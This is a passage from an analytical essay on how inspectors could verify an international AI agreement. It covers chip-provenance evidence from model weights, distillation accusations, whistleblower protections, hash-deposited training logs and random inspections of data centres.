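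But a file, unlike a particle that inspectors collected at a known place, doesn't show where it was made. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that its findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. DeepSeek could have used smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia. It could have bought chips through an overseas subsidiary, a gap in the rules that worried American officials in June, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). Or it could have rented them. Unemployment Labs cites a newspaper report that about 36,000 Blackwells went into Malaysia for use by ByteDance, another Chinese company.

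Renting Blackwell chips abroad was apparently legal. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats this claim from the technology site Tom's Hardware, which was not certain of it. On 16 November the American government announced rules to stop such rentals, as Wright (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*. The weights would look the same whether DeepSeek had smuggled, bought or rented the chips, so the study supports the official's claim about the type of chip but not the claim about Inner Mongolia.

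The match shows only which kind of chip produced the starting values. A company could start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, though Unemployment Labs thinks it more likely that Blackwells did both. Its estimates of the number of chips, such as 2,000 to 3,000 for Kimi K3, depend on this assumption. The Vanguard reports that the researchers are not confident in these estimates.

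The trace is also easy for developers to avoid. A company that generates its starting values on an ordinary processor will leave no Blackwell pattern. The Chinese companies may have underestimated what others could learn from their weights, as North Korea underestimated what inspectors could learn from smears in 1992. If DeepSeek did try to remove the signs, as the official had predicted, it missed this one. Unemployment Labs explained its method, which lets others check the accusation but also shows developers how to avoid leaving the same trace in future models.

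### The charge of copying

The same American official said DeepSeek's model had probably relied on distillation, which means using an older model's answers or judgements to train a new one. The official listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the likely sources. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar allegations. Reuters reported no evidence from the official for this charge either, and no reply to it.

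This charge would be harder to prove in public than the one about chips. The best evidence would be the accuser's own records of who asked the older model which questions. Publishing them would expose customers' questions and show copyists which habits had led to their detection. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence, because the internet now holds so much AI-written text that any developer that collects web pages will train on some of it.

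An independent examiner could compare the accuser's stored answers with the accused company's training data and report only the number of matches. This would protect both companies' secrets fairly well. But the accused would have to give the examiner access to its data, which no international agreement requires. Copying may break a company's terms of use, but it does not violate any arms control treaty.

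### What the proposals would do with a tip

Several groups of researchers have proposed ways for inspectors to verify an AI agreement if governments ever make one. They all expect verification to use national intelligence, but they say less about how to test that intelligence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology, so an agreement made soon would have to depend heavily on people.

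Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, which have decades of experience, rather than give inspectors their own spies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. If the United States and China both joined an agreement, a third country might trust each to catch the other's violations. This would work only as long as the two wanted to expose each other. The third country would also still have to decide whom to believe when Washington made an accusation and Beijing rejected it. Baker and colleagues concede that others would find intelligence harder to verify than most evidence.

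The proposals give more guidance on handling ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then concentrate their ordinary checks on the suspicious company or site. If doubts remained, they could ask for more intrusive access, and in an extreme case demand that the state switch off some or all of its data centres while they investigated. They could ask for clarification even when a tip was too weak to justify a shutdown. The IAEA went through similar early stages with North Korea in 1992.

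*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that would halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and other means.

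The draft aims to let each party verify compliance "to their satisfaction" and gives special support to independent checks by the United States and China. Both countries could therefore act on their own intelligence without showing it to anyone, which would protect their sources very well. But other members would have to take the quality of those sources on trust, as readers of the IAEA's 2011 annex did.

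*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closest to setting a standard of evidence. It suggests that agencies watch high-risk people and organisations, and check financial records for signs that somebody is renting chips or hiring researchers. Inspectors could then search buildings, files and computers under an international warrant, possibly approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted. The paper cites the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections as a model, but notes that no state has used one.

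A judge would improve on the nuclear arrangements. The supplier could show its evidence to one person instead of a board of governments, and the accused state would know that somebody independent had examined it before the inspectors arrived. Much would depend on the judge's strictness. A judge who required proof that a document was authentic would turn down most tips, while one who accepted any plausible story would probably have approved many of the tips that proved useless to UNMOVIC. For its methods of finding secret projects, the paper cites Britain's Butler Review of 2004, which the government set up after such methods had misled it about Iraq.

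The proposals protect whistleblowers more carefully than they protect spies. Baker and colleagues would have companies regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so an employer could not tell who had reported something. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

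These protections may also attract false reports. Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only after somebody has independently confirmed their allegations, which is sensible given Hans Blix's warning that defectors hope for a reward. But an inspectorate can't delay asylum until the allegations are confirmed, because the whistleblower may be in danger as soon as inspectors act on the report.

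AI companies also have secrets that are valuable to rivals, so an accused state could reasonably suspect that a tip was a pretext for stealing a model. Baker and colleagues would limit the risk of theft by having automated tests report only whether a company had complied. If that left doubts, the tests could reveal more, but even a few kilobytes might leak a valuable algorithm. They also cite Harack and colleagues' suggestion that volunteer auditors could work in physical isolation.

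### Hours instead of years

The limits in Scher and colleagues' draft show how little time inspectors might have. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. Suppose it achieves half of that in practice. The 16 chips that anyone may keep would need about two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴. A hidden data centre with 2,000 of them would need less than six days:

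10²⁴ ÷ (2,000 × 10¹⁵) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

Iraq held inspectors off at Abu Ghraib for three days, half the time such a training run takes. Iran kept them away from the building at Parchin for three years and seven months, which would be enough time for more than 200 runs.

An operator can stop a computation in seconds and, if it has already encrypted the records, destroy them almost as quickly by deleting the key. Inspectors found two particles of uranium at Parchin even after years of rebuilding there, but at a data centre whose operator had prepared for a visit, they might find no trace of the computation except warm chips. The traces that Unemployment Labs found would not help either, because the method requires published weights, which a secret project would not release.

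The chips themselves are harder to get rid of. An operator can't load 2,000 of them onto lorries in an hour, and they need a power supply and cooling equipment that satellites or suppliers' records may reveal. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban unmonitored groups of chips, whatever their owner uses them for, so inspectors could establish a violation by finding the chips, without having to prove what they had computed.

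Finding the data centres would still be a problem. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could build its data centre underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites that would not look unusual from above. The emergency shutdown they propose would work only at data centres the inspectors already knew about.

### Witnesses and records

A hidden site is also hard to keep secret because many people work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Counterintelligence officers interviewing five people a day, as in the invented case about the nine readers of a secret report, would need 58 working days to question everyone on the GPT-4 list.

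A state that planned to break an agreement would involve as few people as it could and vet them all. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over some of the engineering. If only 12 people knew the purpose of a training run, the state's security officers could question them all in three days. An intelligence service that had recruited one of the 12 would then have a strong reason to tell the inspectors nothing.

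The evidence would be mostly digital, and forgers have better tools than they had in 2011. A language model can now write a thousand pages of plausible logs and emails in an afternoon, so quantity and consistency would count for less than they did when they helped persuade the IAEA that the documents about Iran were credible. Digital files have no letterhead or ink to examine, and anyone can change their dates. If an agency obtained the files by breaking into a company's network, the company could reply that the intruders might have planted them.

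Inspectors could authenticate digital records better than paper ones if the developer had cooperated beforehand. They would use a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Baker and colleagues suggest using hashes to check that a company makes the same claims in different places.

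An agreement could require developers to deposit hashes of their training logs every week. If an intelligence service later supplied a log, inspectors could calculate its hash and compare it with the deposited one in seconds, without showing the log to anyone else. A match would prove that the developer had held that exact file. But there would be no deposited hash for a secret training run. And if the intelligence service blacked out even one line to protect its source, the hashes would not match unless the developer had hashed each line separately.

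Inspectors could also check whether an authentic log was accurate by repeating some of the work, which the IAEA could not do with an explosive test from 2003. If the log claimed that certain data had turned one version of a model into the next, inspectors could rerun part of that training and compare the results. The rerun might not exactly match even an honest log, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes how the results are rounded. Baker and colleagues think developers could eliminate this variation when they run a finished model, but they describe several of the methods for checking training as unfinished research.

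### Hiding a tip among random visits

Baker and colleagues propose having employees make visits, which would protect whistleblowers because their coworkers would make the same visits. An inspectorate could try to protect its other sources in the same way, by mixing inspections that follow a tip with inspections of randomly chosen sites.

Suppose inspectors make 20 random visits to declared data centres in a year and two visits because of tips. Someone who saw a team arrive and knew nothing else would put the chance that a tip had prompted the visit at 2 in 22, or about 9 per cent. This works only if the visits look alike. If inspectors who have a tip stay longer or walk straight to one row of machines, they reveal that they have one.

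If the inspected state is cheating, it knows more than this observer. Suppose it has 100 declared data centres and breaks the rules at one of them. The random visits give that centre a 20 per cent chance of an inspection during the year, whereas a tip makes an inspection certain. Suppose also that the state initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody has tipped off the inspectors about the centre. In 100 such years, inspectors would come in all 50 of the years with a tip and in ten of the 50 without one. When they arrive, the state should therefore raise its estimate to 50 in 60, or 83 per cent. If inspectors visited every centre every year, the state would learn nothing from their arrival, and its estimate would stay at 50 per cent.

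Random visits cannot disguise an inspection prompted by a tip about an undeclared site. Inspectors choose the sites for random visits from the list of declared data centres, so a hidden one can never come up by chance. If one of the two tips concerns a hidden data centre, the state will know that something gave it away as soon as the inspectors ask to go there. Making 200 or 2,000 random visits to declared centres instead of 20 would not change this.

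Inspectors could make it harder for a state to tell how they had found a hidden site. After a tip, they could look for other evidence, such as heat in an infrared satellite image or a power line that serves no known factory, and cite that when they asked for access. The state would then have to consider that a satellite might have found the building before anyone talked. Inspectors could also choose some of their random visits from all buildings with a large enough electricity supply, declared or not. If they made 18 such visits and two that followed tips, an observer would put the chance that any one visit followed a tip at 10 per cent. But governments would have to let inspectors into buildings that nobody suspected, such as steelworks and cold stores.
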